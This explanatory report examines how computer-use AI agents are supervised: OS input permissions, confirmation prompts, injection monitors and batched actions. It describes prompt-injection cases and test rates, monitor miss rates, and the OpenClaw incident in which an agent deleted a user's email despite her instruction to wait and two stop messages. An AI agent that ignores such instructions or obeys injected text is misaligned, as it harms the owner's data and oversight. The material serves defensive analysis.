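The bigger drawback is that the owner can't see what Codex is doing, because the cover that keeps strangers from reading her mail also hides it from her. If she is standing at the desk, she knows that Codex is working, whereas she could miss Claude's brief notification if she arrived halfway through a task. But if Codex has addressed the invoice to the wrong person, she can't see the mistake and has no particular reason to press a key. From her phone she can steer the task and get a notification when it finishes, but she can't use the computer's keyboard.

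OpenAI's safety advice is difficult to follow during locked use. The company tells owners to cancel the task if Codex starts using the wrong window, but nobody can see which window it is using. It also tells them to stay present for payments, credentials and account settings, but if they have chosen "Always allow" for a finance app, Codex can enter it without a prompt while they are out.

The case for the feature is that people were already leaving their Macs unlocked. heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* notes that remote tasks previously required an unlocked Mac, which it calls insecure. A covered screen that relocks at a touch is clearly better than an open desktop in an empty office. However, heise online and MacRumors relay OpenAI's description of the safeguards without testing them, so their reports don't show how well the plug-in resists a determined attacker.

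### The same invoice with each agent

Suppose the owner is back at her desk, the agent is about to forward the invoice, and she wants to know what it is doing. Her position depends on the product and on the state of the machine:

| Agent | What she sees of the mail program | What happens if she moves the real mouse |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Cua Driver, in the background | Nothing if her report covers it, unless she has turned on the Mac preview | The agent carries on |
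| Codex on an unlocked Mac | Nothing of the window if her report covers it; OpenAI doesn't specify whether the cursor stays visible | The agent carries on |
| Codex on a locked Mac | Only the cover | The Mac relocks and Codex can't use the app |
| Codex on Windows | The window and the moving pointer | OpenAI doesn't specify a stop; the movement may spoil a click |

*Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026) explains that an agent can click in covered or even minimized windows by sending the clicks through the accessibility tree. Some keystrokes fail in minimized windows, and Cua's suggestions to developers for those cases include having the agent press an equivalent button, such as "Submit". An agent could therefore send an email while the owner has the mail program minimized to the Dock.

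Moving the mouse can't serve as a stop in background control, because the owner is supposed to be using the mouse and would halt the agent whenever she scrolled through her report. Locked use can treat any touch as a stop only because nobody should be at the machine. In foreground control, the owner might grab the mouse to stop the agent or just bump the desk, so a harness would need a threshold for how much movement counts as a stop.

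Cua's driver can also switch between background and foreground control within a task. For drawing programs and games that ignore background input, Cua advises retrying the action in the foreground "while nobody is using the machine". If the owner is typing her report when an agent does this, the program's window comes forward and her next few keystrokes may land in it. The badge would read "foreground" while the action is active, so she would have very little time to stop typing.

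## What Windows, macOS and Linux can enforce

Agent cursors, app approvals and stop keys are usually part of the agent's own software, and a bug there can disable them. The operating system runs beneath that software and delivers its clicks, so even when that software fails, the system can block the clicks, label them or confine the agent to a separate account. Windows, macOS and Linux differ in which of these they do.

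### How Windows marks injected input

A Windows program doesn't need the owner's permission to inject clicks and keystrokes. It can call a function named SendInput, which inserts them into the same stream as input from the physical mouse and keyboard.

Windows labels mouse and keyboard input that software has injected. A program can read these labels by installing a low-level hook, a routine that receives each event before any application does. In Microsoft's developer reference, the record of each mouse or keyboard event has one flag for injected input and another for injected input that came from a program with lower privileges.

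A harness could use the first flag to distinguish the owner's Esc keypress from one the agent generates, so that only the owner's stops the run. The flag would also help when Codex moves the real pointer on Windows, because movement without the flag suggests that a person is moving the mouse.

However, the flag doesn't identify the program that injected the event, which could be a macro tool or an on-screen keyboard. It also misses much of what a background agent does. When Cua's driver triggers a button through the accessibility tree or posts a message to one window, nothing enters the input stream, so the hook has nothing to inspect. A monitor that relied on the flag could show the agent as idle while it was sending emails in a window behind the owner's report.

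### The Windows privilege rule

Windows gives each running program an integrity level, which is higher for programs that run with administrator rights. Microsoft's *User Account Control* describes User Interface Privilege Isolation, a rule that stops a program from sending messages to a program at a higher level or installing hooks in it. The rule doesn't apply between programs at the same level.

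This protects an installer that runs as administrator, but not the owner's mail program or browser, which normally run at the same level as the agent. It doesn't hide the protected window either. Nous Research found that Hermes can take a screenshot of a window running as administrator, though it can't click there.

Microsoft warns that when this rule blocks SendInput, neither the function's return value nor the usual error code identifies the rule as the cause. The harness may therefore not be able to detect why its click failed, so it needs to check the screen before it lets the agent continue.

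Windows has an exception called UIAccess for accessibility software, which may need to operate any window. A program with UIAccess can send input to any application and read input at all levels. Microsoft's *Why is it so hard to write a program* (2012) explains that the program must be digitally signed and stored in a protected system folder because the exception bypasses the privilege rule. An owner can also give an agent more access without UIAccess. Nous Research suggests starting Hermes from an administrator's terminal if it has to operate administrator windows, but this removes the protection.

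A developer could also use the rule to protect a safeguard. If a monitoring program runs as administrator and the agent doesn't, the agent can't undo the owner's stop by clicking the monitor's "Resume" button. Some keystrokes can still reach the monitor, so it shouldn't accept Enter as an answer.

### A separate Windows account for the agent

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the agent workspace, where an agent has its own Windows account, session and desktop while the owner keeps working in hers. In December 2025, Microsoft still described the workspace as a preview for Windows Insiders, who test unfinished versions of Windows. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the PC.

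The separate account makes it easier to tell who did what. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says that applications and actions driven by its agent, Copilot Actions, run under the agent's account instead of the owner's. The account should also identify the agent when it presses a button through the accessibility tree, where the injected-input flag doesn't help. Administrators can follow what agent accounts do in the event logs, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025).

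Windows treats the agent as another user. In one known issue, an owner who tries to shut down the PC during an active Copilot Actions conversation may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC."

The account also limits the agent's access to files. Starting with preview build 26100.7344, the owner can choose whether each agent may use six of her folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures. She can always allow access, never allow it, or have Windows ask her first. The choice applies to all six folders together, so an agent that needs one invoice from Downloads also gets access to her photos.

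The agent can open any program installed for all users, but it has only limited access to the rest of the owner's profile, where programs often keep their sign-in data. Her mail program would presumably open without her mailbox. If she signs in to her mail from the agent's account so that the agent can forward an invoice, the separate account no longer protects that mailbox from a wrong click.

Microsoft says the owner can authorize, monitor and take over the agent's actions in the workspace. Windows Central's *Microsoft just revealed how Windows 11 is evolving into an agentic OS* reports that the owner can also shut the session down immediately. Shutting down the session is a stronger stop than sending a chat message, because Windows doesn't have to wait for the agent to read it.

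Microsoft's stated goals are for users to approve all of an agent's actions, review multi-step plans and monitor them as they run. It also wants Windows to be able to verify an agent's activity with a tamper-evident log, which shows whether anyone has altered it. But the permissions it documents cover folders and connectors, and it describes no setting that makes Windows hold each click for approval.

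The workspace also protects the owner only from agents that run inside it. Codex on Windows uses her active desktop, so she doesn't get the separate account or session.

The Windows taskbar can show what some agents outside the workspace are doing. Petri's *Ignite 2025* describes an icon that shows an agent's status and a card that displays its progress when the owner points at the icon. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11* reports that this support appeared in build 26200.8313 and rolled out in April 2026. It is optional and off by default, and developers have to connect their agents to it, so a missing icon doesn't mean that no agent is running.

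### What a Mac owner grants

macOS is stricter than Windows about who may control other programs. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* explains that the owner receives an alert when a third-party app tries to do this, and has to turn on permission for the app in the Mac's settings.

On macOS, any agent that works from screenshots needs the same two permissions as Claude, Accessibility and Screen Recording. Screen Recording alone lets it watch a mail program but not click in it. If it has only Accessibility, it can read and operate the program's buttons and text fields but can't take a screenshot to check the result. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) also lists Input Monitoring, a separate permission in macOS 15.3.1 for reading input from the mouse, trackpad and keyboard.

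The macOS Accessibility permission covers every app, and the owner can't limit it to one task, such as processing invoices, or exclude a particular button, such as Send. Apple warned in its macOS 11 guide that apps with this permission can also access the owner's contacts, calendar and other information. If Anthropic's harness fails to restrict Claude to the approved apps, macOS still allows Claude to control the others.

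The permission can also cover programs other than the agent. Many agents are written in JavaScript and run through a shared program called Node. OpenClaw warns that if the owner grants Accessibility to Node, any JavaScript package launched through the same copy of Node may inherit the permission. It recommends granting the permission to a signed app with its own identity instead. Similarly, if an owner grants the permission to her terminal so that Claude Code can work there, other programs she starts from that terminal may inherit it.

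The macOS Accessibility permission does not expire, but Apple has experimented with an expiring permission for screen recording. In a beta of macOS 15, owners could allow an app to record the screen for one month before being asked again, according to TechRadar's *On macOS Sequoia you’ll only have to deal with screen recording permission*. A monthly reminder may help an owner notice a forgotten agent, but it does not prevent wrong clicks.

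macOS can record which process posted an input event, which helps a harness recognise its own clicks. This information is for programs to read, though, and macOS has no known on-screen sign that an app is controlling the mouse or keyboard. The switch in the settings shows that an agent may control the Mac, whether or not it is doing so now.

### More than a new name in macOS 27

Apple released macOS 27, called Golden Gate, on 14 September 2026 (The Eclectic Light Company, *Golden Gate*, 2026). By then it had renamed the Accessibility list "Device Control and Data Access". A developer reported the change in beta 6 in *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. In *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5*, dmccluskey (2026) reported that administrators had already seen prompts with that name in beta 5, and one reply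 described the new setting in the general release. The new name is better because it makes clear that the owner is granting access to data as well as control.

Before macOS 27, companies could install a profile that granted an app Accessibility permission on employees' Macs without asking the employees. Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates*, a pre-release document, says that macOS 27 removes this ability and lets companies only suggest permissions for an app. When an employee first opens the app, the Mac shows one prompt with the company's name, its reason and "Allow" as the default button. An employee who chooses "Not Now" gets the usual separate prompts. Screen recording isn't on Apple's list of permissions that companies can suggest this way.

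The betas didn't follow this plan consistently. Some developers found that macOS ignored their old profiles, while others found that the profiles still worked but users could now turn the permission off. An Apple engineer confirmed that letting users turn it off was intentional: "We really want the user to be in control here."

That switch is the most useful part of the change for an owner whose agent is out of control. One developer reported that a program loses its access when the user turns the switch off and regains it when she turns it back on. The owner can therefore stop an agent's clicks even if its harness doesn't respond to her. This takes longer than pressing Esc because she has to find the right settings page, possibly while the agent is using her pointer.

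The switch doesn't affect tools that work without the screen, such as the typed commands that deleted Summer Yue's mail.

The developers also reported two faults. In beta 5, one program could no longer control other apps after its user turned the permission off and on again, although macOS still reported to the program that it had permission. In a later test, when a company profile had granted the permission to a command-line program, macOS locked the switch on, which the developer took for a bug. The second fault matters because many agents are command-line programs. These are individual reports from test versions, and Apple may have fixed both faults before the release.

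Another developer found that Accessibility permission alone wasn't enough for an event tap, which lets a program watch input across the whole system. In beta 6, creating one triggered an extra prompt. A harness might use an event tap for its stop key. If the owner declined the prompt, the agent could still click but Esc might not stop it, so it would be safer for the harness to test its stop key before starting.

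In *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, an administrator complains that employees can now disable security software that needs the Accessibility permission, and asks Apple to let companies lock the permission on managed Macs. An agent and a program that monitors it can both rely on this permission, so Apple's choice makes it easier for an employee to stop the agent but also lets her turn off the monitoring program.

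Apple has also made the switch harder to bypass. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that macOS 27 moved the user's permissions database to a protected location, so an attacker with full access to the disk can no longer change the privacy settings stored there. An agent with broad access to files shouldn't be able to grant itself control of the Mac by editing the database.

### Linux depends on the display system

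Many Linux desktops still support X11, a display system from the 1980s. Any program that connects to an X11 display can normally inject clicks and keystrokes through the XTest extension, and it can also capture other programs' windows. There is no permission prompt for either, and users have no simple switch to block one program's clicks while leaving it open.

Wayland, the newer system, gives more control to the display server, the program that draws the windows and passes input to them. An ordinary Wayland application can't send clicks to another one directly. Desktops such as GNOME and KDE offer a remote-desktop portal for programs that need to, including remote support tools. An agent could use it as follows:

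1. The agent's harness asks the portal for a session and lists the devices it wants to imitate, such as a keyboard and pointer.
2. The desktop shows the owner a dialog, where she can allow or refuse this. The harness can request access to the screen in the same session.
3. If she agrees, the harness connects to the display server through libei, a library for emulated input.
4. The display server receives the agent's clicks through this connection and passes them to the applications.
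5. When the owner ends the session, the display server closes the connection. It can also pause the agent's devices without closing it.

The main advantage over X11 is that the agent's input arrives over a separate connection. The display server can therefore identify the agent's clicks and block them while the owner's mouse keeps working. After that, the harness can't deliver clicks even if it ignores a stop request.

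Permission can last for one session, for as long as the program is running, or until the owner revokes it. Desktops differ in what they show her during that time. GNOME, for example, shows a screen-sharing icon in its top bar. Her consent covers the whole keyboard or pointer, so an agent allowed to click in a spreadsheet can also click Send in the mail program.

libei reached version 1.0 in 2023, but not every desktop supports it, and agents may use something else. For Hermes, Nous Research lists XTest on X11 and a virtual keyboard on Wayland instead of the portal. Some Wayland desktops accept a virtual keyboard without showing the portal's dialog. An owner who has moved to Wayland therefore can't assume that every agent had to ask her.

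### The systems compared

The protection an owner gets depends on how the agent connects as well as on the operating system:

| System | Who grants control | How long it lasts | Does the system show active control? | Can it tell the agent's input from the owner's? | Who can revoke it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Windows, owner's session | Nobody, for programs at the same or a lower level | While the agent runs | Only through the optional taskbar feature | Flags injected events, but not button presses through the accessibility tree | Owner, by closing the agent |
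| Windows agent workspace (preview) | Administrator enables it; owner sets folder access | Until someone turns it off or ends the session | Owner can monitor the workspace | Yes, by account | Administrator; owner can end the session |
| macOS 27 | Owner | Until revoked | No known sign for mouse and keyboard control | Partly, by the process that posted the event | Owner, normally even on a company Mac |
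| Linux with X11 | Nobody | While the agent is connected | No | Not reliably | Owner, by closing the agent |
| Linux with the portal and libei | Owner | One session, while the agent runs, or until revoked | Depends on the desktop | Yes, by connection | Owner, through the desktop |

In theory, the Linux portal is the best fit for an agent that shares the owner's desktop, because it combines consent with a connection that the system can cut. The Windows workspace offers better separation, but loses part of that benefit if the agent needs the owner's signed-in mail program. On a Mac, the owner can reliably refuse to let the agent control anything, but the system offers little help in following what the agent does.

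### A permitted click can still be wrong

Suppose the owner has two clients named Miller and asks the agent to invoice one of them, but the agent chooses the other and clicks Send. The operating system has no basis for blocking that click, because a correct click would have the same flag on Windows, use the same permission on a Mac and arrive through the same connection on Linux.

The system could read the recipient's name through the accessibility tree, but it would still have to determine which Miller the owner meant. That may be clear from her request, or from a phone call she had that morning and never mentioned to the agent.

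Physical input doesn't prove intent either. If the owner clicks "Allow" in a dialog without noticing that an invoice is going to the wrong address, the system can establish that the click came from her mouse, but not that she meant to send the invoice there.

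## Confirmation before consequential actions: OpenAI and Gemini

A confirmation holds an agent's action until the owner approves it. If two clients are named Miller, the owner can usually catch an invoice addressed to the wrong one, which an operating system can't do, as long as the agent shows her the recipient before it clicks Send. But an agent that asked before every click would be slower than doing the job by hand, so something has to determine which steps need confirmation.

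Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, relied mostly on the model itself to recognise a consequential step and ask the owner to confirm it. In Google's developer interface for its Gemini models, a separate safety system labels proposed actions, and the harness pauses when a label requires it.

### Buying a pair of shoes

Suppose the owner asks for a pair of running shoes from a shop that already has her card details.

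With Operator, the model finds the shoes, puts them in the basket and goes through the checkout. OpenAI wanted it to ask before any action that changes something in the outside world, such as placing an order or sending an email. At the "Place order" button, the model should therefore ask whether to go ahead instead of clicking, so nothing happens in the browser until the user answers. If the model doesn't recognise that the button places the order, perhaps because the shop has labelled it "Continue", it clicks without asking, and the user finds out only afterwards.

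With Gemini, the same purchase takes the route that Google describes in its developer guide:

1. The model proposes a click on "Place order". The request contains the coordinates and, with current models, a short statement of what the click is for.
2. Google's safety system classifies the click as allowed, requiring confirmation or blocked. Retail checkout belongs to "financial transactions", one of seven policy categories. The others cover messages, new accounts, changes to files, sensitive records, consent banners and legal terms.
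3. If the click requires confirmation, the harness shows the owner the system's explanation and waits for her answer.
4. If she agrees, the harness clicks and reports her approval to Google along with the result. If she refuses, it drops the click.

A program can act on the label more easily than on a message because the harness only has to read one field. The label may also catch a "Continue" button that the model misjudged, but Google's guide doesn't report how often the labels are right.

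The pause also depends on the developer. The basic sample program in Google's guide carries out every click without checking the label. Google shows the missing check further down, but the function meant to ask the owner only prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. A developer who copied both pieces unchanged would have an agent that places the order and then reports that the owner approved it, although nobody asked her. Google does tell developers to prompt the user, and sample code is meant to be completed, but an owner using the finished product can't easily tell whether the developer added a working prompt.

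Developers can also turn off some policy categories. In one of Google's examples, the developer disables the category for changes to files because the task is to archive old logs. Google warns that the system may still request confirmation even when a category is disabled, so the harness has to handle those requests.

OpenAI and Google each use more than one approach. OpenAI's Operator had a separate monitor for prompt injection. Google offers developers a sample instruction that tells the model when to ask for confirmation and to look at the latest screen after the user confirms. This second look is sensible because the page may have changed while the user was deciding.

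### How OpenAI tested Operator

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) contains unusually specific figures on confirmations. OpenAI began by running the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe:

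- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases in which the model removed email labels in bulk
- a reminder to take medication with the wrong date
- a food order with the wrong item.

OpenAI then tested whether the model, with its safeguards in place, asked for confirmation when it should. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked in 92% of the cases that needed confirmation, on average. If misses are independent, a task with five consequential steps has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.92⁵) of at least one missed confirmation.

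The card doesn't report how often Operator showed unnecessary confirmation prompts. An owner who gets many of these prompts may start approving them out of habit.

OpenAI also credits confirmations with reducing the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't show the calculation. The number is close to the 92% above. If OpenAI derived one from the other, it assumed that the owner catches every mistake she is asked about. She might well catch the wrong item in a food order, but the wrong date on a medication reminder is easier to overlook, and she can't catch it at all if the prompt leaves out the date. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent says it has selected all the emails under a label and is about to delete them, but doesn't say how many there are.

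OpenAI intended Operator to refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes decisions outright, rather than ask the user to confirm them. On a set of artificial test cases, it refused 94% of the tasks it should have refused.

On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator also had a "watch mode", which paused the task when the user became inactive or left the page and let her resume it when she returned. The card describes this feature but gives no test result for it. Watch mode can detect that someone is at the page, which most of the products described so far don't do, but it can't detect whether she is reading what the agent types.

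The prompt injection tests used 31 scenarios that had each fooled an earlier version of the model. Without safeguards, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Written instructions alone lowered this to 47%, and the final model's rate was 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

The injection monitor caught that one. This separate model checked the screen and paused Operator when it detected a possible attack. It detected 99% of 77 attempts from sessions in which testers tried to break the system, missing one borderline example that hadn't worked on Operator anyway. OpenAI had raised this figure from 79% in a single day after one session produced new attacks. The quick repair is encouraging, but the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks until testers found them.

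The monitor also raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. Real attacks are probably much rarer than that. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the owner would see about 34 false warnings for every true one, and might reasonably expect the next one to be false too.

These results describe an early product. When OpenAI opened the model to developers in March 2025, it reported that the model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, and recommended human oversight outside the browser. The code examples in OpenAI's current guide use newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, and an agent built on one of them could do better or worse than Operator's 92%.

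### What OpenAI wants developers to confirm

OpenAI's current guidance for developers sorts actions by how much the owner has to be involved:

| What the owner does | Examples |
| :- | :- |
| Takes over and performs the step herself | The last step of a password change; getting past a browser's security warning or a paywall |
| Approves the action immediately before it happens | Deleting data; sending or posting anything in her name; confirming a payment; installing newly downloaded software; changing sharing settings; solving a CAPTCHA; medical-care actions |
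| Can approve it in her original request | Logging in to a site she named; uploading files; moving or renaming files; accepting a browser's permission prompts; sharing sensitive data for a purpose she specified |

Under these rules, an agent told to "Send the March invoice to Miller" must still ask before it clicks Send, which gives the owner a chance to notice if it has picked the wrong Miller. But "Upload the March invoice to my accountant's site" can be enough for the agent to proceed without asking again. The distinction is debatable, because both actions give a document to somebody else, and a file on the wrong site can be as hard to get back as an email.

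OpenAI wants the agent to do as much safe work as it can before asking for confirmation. If the agent waits until an email is ready to send, it can name the recipient and the attachment instead of asking a vague question at the start. It may combine several risky actions in one question if they are imminent and well defined. For example, it could show the owner ten finished invoices with their recipients and ask once, but it shouldn't ask for permission to send whatever emails turn out to be necessary.

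If the owner declines, the harness has to send the model a record of which actions ran and which didn't. Otherwise the model might mark the invoice as sent in her accounts when it never went out.

OpenAI's rule that on-screen text never counts as permission also covers emails, PDFs and other people's text that the owner pasted into the conversation. If a supplier's email contains the sentence "the customer has approved this payment", the agent still has to ask the owner before paying.

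OpenAI wants developers to enforce these rules in code as well as in the model's instructions. A developer who follows them must make the agent ask for confirmation before it sends any email, a stricter safeguard than OpenAI promises users of its own Codex.

### Typing can be too late

OpenAI wants the agent to ask for confirmation before it types sensitive information, rather than just before it submits the form, because "typing sensitive data into a form counts as transmission".

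A web page can run a script that reads each form field as it changes and sends the contents to a server before the user presses "Submit". This rule is therefore less strict than it may seem to most people, who think of a form as private until then. Shops and insurers can use such scripts to save a half-finished form or to follow up with people who abandon one.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to find out what health insurance would cost her. The agent opens a comparison site and fills in the form:

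1. It types her name and phone number. The page's script sends both to the site's server.
2. It types her date of birth and the name of a medicine she takes. The script sends those as well.
3. It reaches the "Submit" button and asks whether to send the form.
4. She sees that she has never heard of the company, and declines.

As she instructed, the harness doesn't click. But the company already has her phone number and medical information, and she may believe she prevented that. If the site is fraudulent, its operator doesn't need a working "Submit" button to collect them.

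Google's sample instruction for Gemini instead has the model fill in forms and write messages first, then ask for confirmation once all the information is on the screen but before the final step. For a bank transfer, the model enters the recipient and the amount and stops before "Send". The owner can then check the complete entry. This works well where typing has no effect, as in a draft that stays on her computer. On the insurance form, however, the model can disclose information before it asks.

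The same instruction from Google also requires the model to ask before revealing a card or bank account number. This conflicts with the rule to complete the form before asking when the form requires such a number. The model could follow either rule, so a developer who prefers OpenAI's order should write it into the instruction.

A harness can check typing more easily than a click at coordinates, because a request to type contains the text. The harness could pause before typing anything that looks like a card number or matches a phone number the owner has stored. It would have more trouble recognizing the name of a medicine, which looks like any other word.

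An agent can also share data by opening a link. A web address can carry data after a question mark, so opening one that contains the owner's email address sends that email address to the site. OpenAI counts this as transmission. Safeguards that watch only forms and buttons miss it, because the agent neither fills in a field nor presses "Submit".

Approving each field before the agent types it would be tiresome for the owner. OpenAI avoids this by accepting specific consent in the original request. If she writes "Get me a quote from this insurer, and use my phone number and date of birth", the agent can type those two without asking again. It would still have to ask about the medicine, which her request doesn't cover.

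### Anthropic's change from asking to checking

A sign of prompt injection can also be a reason to ask the user for confirmation, whether or not the next action looks consequential. In a September 2025 version of its documentation, Anthropic said that when its classifiers found a possible injection in a screenshot, they would steer the model to ask for confirmation before the next action. By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced this with the current wording, in which the model checks whether the instruction really came from the user.

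The two descriptions differ in how the agent can handle an email that tells it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Under the earlier description, the agent stops and asks the owner, who learns of the attack and can delete the email or end the task. Under the present one, the model can compare the email with the owner's request, conclude that she never asked for any forwarding, and carry on with its work. She isn't interrupted, but she may not learn of the attack.

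The change makes sense because a model that can see the owner's request can often judge for itself whether a flagged screen is harmless. If Anthropic's classifiers raise false alarms at a rate similar to that of Operator's monitor, the earlier version would have regularly interrupted owners over harmless screens.

The drawback is that the check relies on the model to tell whether instructions came from the owner, and a successful injection works because the model mistakes someone else's instructions for the owner's. The classifier's warning should make the model more careful, but if it still gets the answer wrong, the present description doesn't guarantee a question that would let the owner correct it.

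In some cases, the check may still end with the model asking a person what to do. Anthropic continues to offer an opt-out to developers whose agents run without a human in the loop, which would be of little use if the model never asked. Anthropic also still tells developers to have a human confirm financial transactions, cookie notices, terms of service and other decisions with real consequences, and to make that check before each action, even when one response contains several.

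The other two companies leave less of the decision to the model, at least in principle. OpenAI's guidance is for the agent to stop, tell the user what looks suspicious and ask how to proceed. Google offers a detector that scans screenshots for hidden instructions and blocks execution when it finds one, but developers have to turn it on.

### When the question never arrives

A model can decide to ask the owner for confirmation without the request reaching them. In May 2025, a developer working with the model behind Operator described such a case in *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, a post on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI's interface then listed warnings from separate safety checks, and the harness had to acknowledge each one before the task could continue. The developer reported that the model's reasoning summary sometimes read "Confirming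 action X with user" while the list was empty.

The harness therefore had nothing to show the owner or acknowledge. When the developer repeated the request, the task ended as completed without further action. This is one developer's report about a preview model, and the pending action was only a screenshot. But an owner in this situation might think the agent had finished the job when it had been waiting for her to answer a question she never saw.

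The opposite failure, in which the agent acts without asking, is more dangerous. This happened with Summer Yue's inbox in February 2026. The agent, OpenClaw, was already archiving old email from other accounts when she gave it access to this one too. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

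That sentence was the only confirmation mechanism, and it was part of the chat that OpenClaw later condensed. The condensed version still included the main task but apparently not the condition attached to it.

Lost text may be only part of the explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one. If she did, the agent may have had a standing instruction to act that conflicted with her request to wait.

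Her orders to stop were also messages to the model. She sent two, worded differently, and neither worked. Commenters told her that OpenClaw's code recognises a plain "stop", a claim that Tom's Hardware repeats without testing. If they are right, sending that word alone might have halted the agent. That would still be a poor design, because somebody watching her email disappear is unlikely to think about the wording.

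Other outlets, including Krebs on Security (2026), also rely on Yue's posts, and it isn't clear how much email she lost. In a Fortune column, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Ahmed (2026) quotes a speaker who says the agent deleted the entire inbox. *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records only that it reportedly "attempted to delete emails".

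The agent in this case worked through typed commands rather than a mouse pointer, but a rule such as "ask before you click Send" is just as easy to lose if it exists only in the conversation.

When Yue asked the agent afterwards what had happened, it acknowledged her instruction and said it would make it a permanent rule. It wrote the rule into a memory file, whose contents are kept when OpenClaw condenses a conversation. That is a better place for the rule than the chat, but the model can still fail to follow it. Operator's model missed one confirmation in twelve even though it had not lost any of its instructions.

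Anthropic's Cowork has a firmer safeguard for permanent file deletion. The owner must select "Allow" in a permission prompt before Claude can delete the files. A prompt like this can work even if the model has lost the owner's instructions. But Anthropic promises it only for permanently deleting files, so an agent that moved a whole inbox to the trash by clicking in a mail program might never trigger it.

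## Several clicks and keystrokes in one model response

A permission prompt in the harness's code needs a point at which the harness can still hold back the next action. If the model requests one click at a time, that point comes before every click, because the harness has to go back to the model anyway. If one response contains several actions, the harness already has the next action when it finishes the current one, and it pauses between them only if the developer has written a pause.

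### What the model returns

In Anthropic's computer toolset of August 2026, a batch is a response with several blocks, one for each action. Anthropic's example of a search for a cat picture has three blocks: a click near the top of the screen, the typed words "pictures of cats" and a screenshot. The harness runs them in that order and returns all three results in a single message. It can't run them in parallel, as it might with several database lookups, because the typed words go wherever the click has put the keyboard focus.

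If one action fails, the harness skips the rest. It returns a description of the error for the failed action and, for each skipped action, a fixed notice that it did not run because an earlier action failed. Claude then reads how far the batch got and makes a new plan. The harness has to answer every block, including the skipped ones, or Anthropic's interface rejects the next request. A program that reads only the first block of each response would therefore click once and then fail.

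OpenAI's computer tool puts the actions into one call as an ordered list. In OpenAI's example, the model clicks a search field and then types "penguin". In the preview version, each call carried only one action, according to OpenAI's migration notes.

| | Anthropic's toolset | OpenAI's computer tool |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Form of the batch | A separate block for each action | One call with an ordered list |
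| Who runs it | The harness, in order | The harness, in order |
| What the harness returns | A result for each action | One screenshot for the whole list |
| After a failure | The harness skips the rest and reports each skipped action | The desktop sample raises an error, so the rest doesn't run |
| Next screenshot | Usually the last action of the batch; otherwise the harness can add one | After the whole list |

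OpenAI also tells developers not to run an action that the model has only partly generated. Otherwise, if the connection breaks while the model is writing an email, the harness might type half a sentence and treat the action as complete.

In Anthropic's sample code, an action counts as failed only if the code that carries it out raises an error. If the model clicks the wrong button, the code returns a confirmation that it clicked at the requested point and continues to the next action. Stopping at the first failure therefore protects against a broken harness or an impossible request, but not against most of the mistakes an owner would worry about.

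The model can't correct such a mistake midway either, because it receives no screenshot until the batch is over. Even a screenshot taken during the batch doesn't help, since the harness returns it with all the other results.

### Fewer trips to the model

Agents batch actions to save time. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between a screenshot and the resulting action on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The model spends most of that time thinking.

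At this average, six actions in six separate responses take about 39 seconds. If the model returns all six at once and the harness runs them a tenth of a second apart, they take about seven seconds. Newer models may be faster, but returning the actions together still saves time because the harness waits for the model once instead of six times.

Toolmakers push agents to batch actions for this reason. Kernel, which hosts browsers for agents, describes batches as a way to reduce delay. An example in its developer reference clicks, types, presses Return, waits a second and takes a screenshot in one request. The *batch_actions* listing on Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents, describes an open-source Mac tool that accepts up to 20 actions at a time. The model's instructions are to always use the tool unless it has to read the result of one action before choosing the next.

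That exception is sensible but leaves the judgement to the model, which may treat the next step as predictable when it isn't. For example, the mail program may suggest two people with the same surname.

### Six actions that send an email

An owner has the March invoice open in her mail program and asks the agent to send it to her client Miller with a short note. Working from a screenshot of the open message, the model might return this batch:

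1. Click "Forward" at (610, 88).
2. Type "Miller" in the recipient field.
3. Press Return to accept the first suggested address.
4. Click in the message area at (540, 420).
5. Type "Here is the March invoice. Please pay by Friday."
6. Click "Send" at (905, 88).

Only the first action targets something that was on the screen when the model chose it. The draft, the suggested addresses and the Send button appear later, so the model has to guess where they will be.

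A developer could ask the owner to approve the whole batch before it starts. She can then check the text of the note and see that the email is meant for somebody called Miller, but she can't check the address. Pressing Return will accept whichever address the mail program lists first, and the program hasn't produced its list yet. If she has two clients called Miller, she won't know which of them she is approving an email to.

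The coordinates are even less informative. The harness could mark (905, 88) on the current screenshot, but the mark would fall on whatever is there now, perhaps the "Archive" button above the open invoice. The label "Send" comes from the model, so it shows the owner the intended target, which may differ from what the click will hit.

The harness has the same problem. Suppose it must ask before any click on a Send button. At the start of the batch, it can't tell whether the rule applies to action 6, because there is no Send button yet. Just before action 6, it can look up the control at those coordinates in the accessibility tree, as Cua's driver does on Windows, and identify it as "Send".

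Anthropic wants any human confirmation to come before each action because a single response may contain all the steps of a task. In this example, a harness that checks once per response would check before the agent clicks "Forward" and not again until after the email has been sent.

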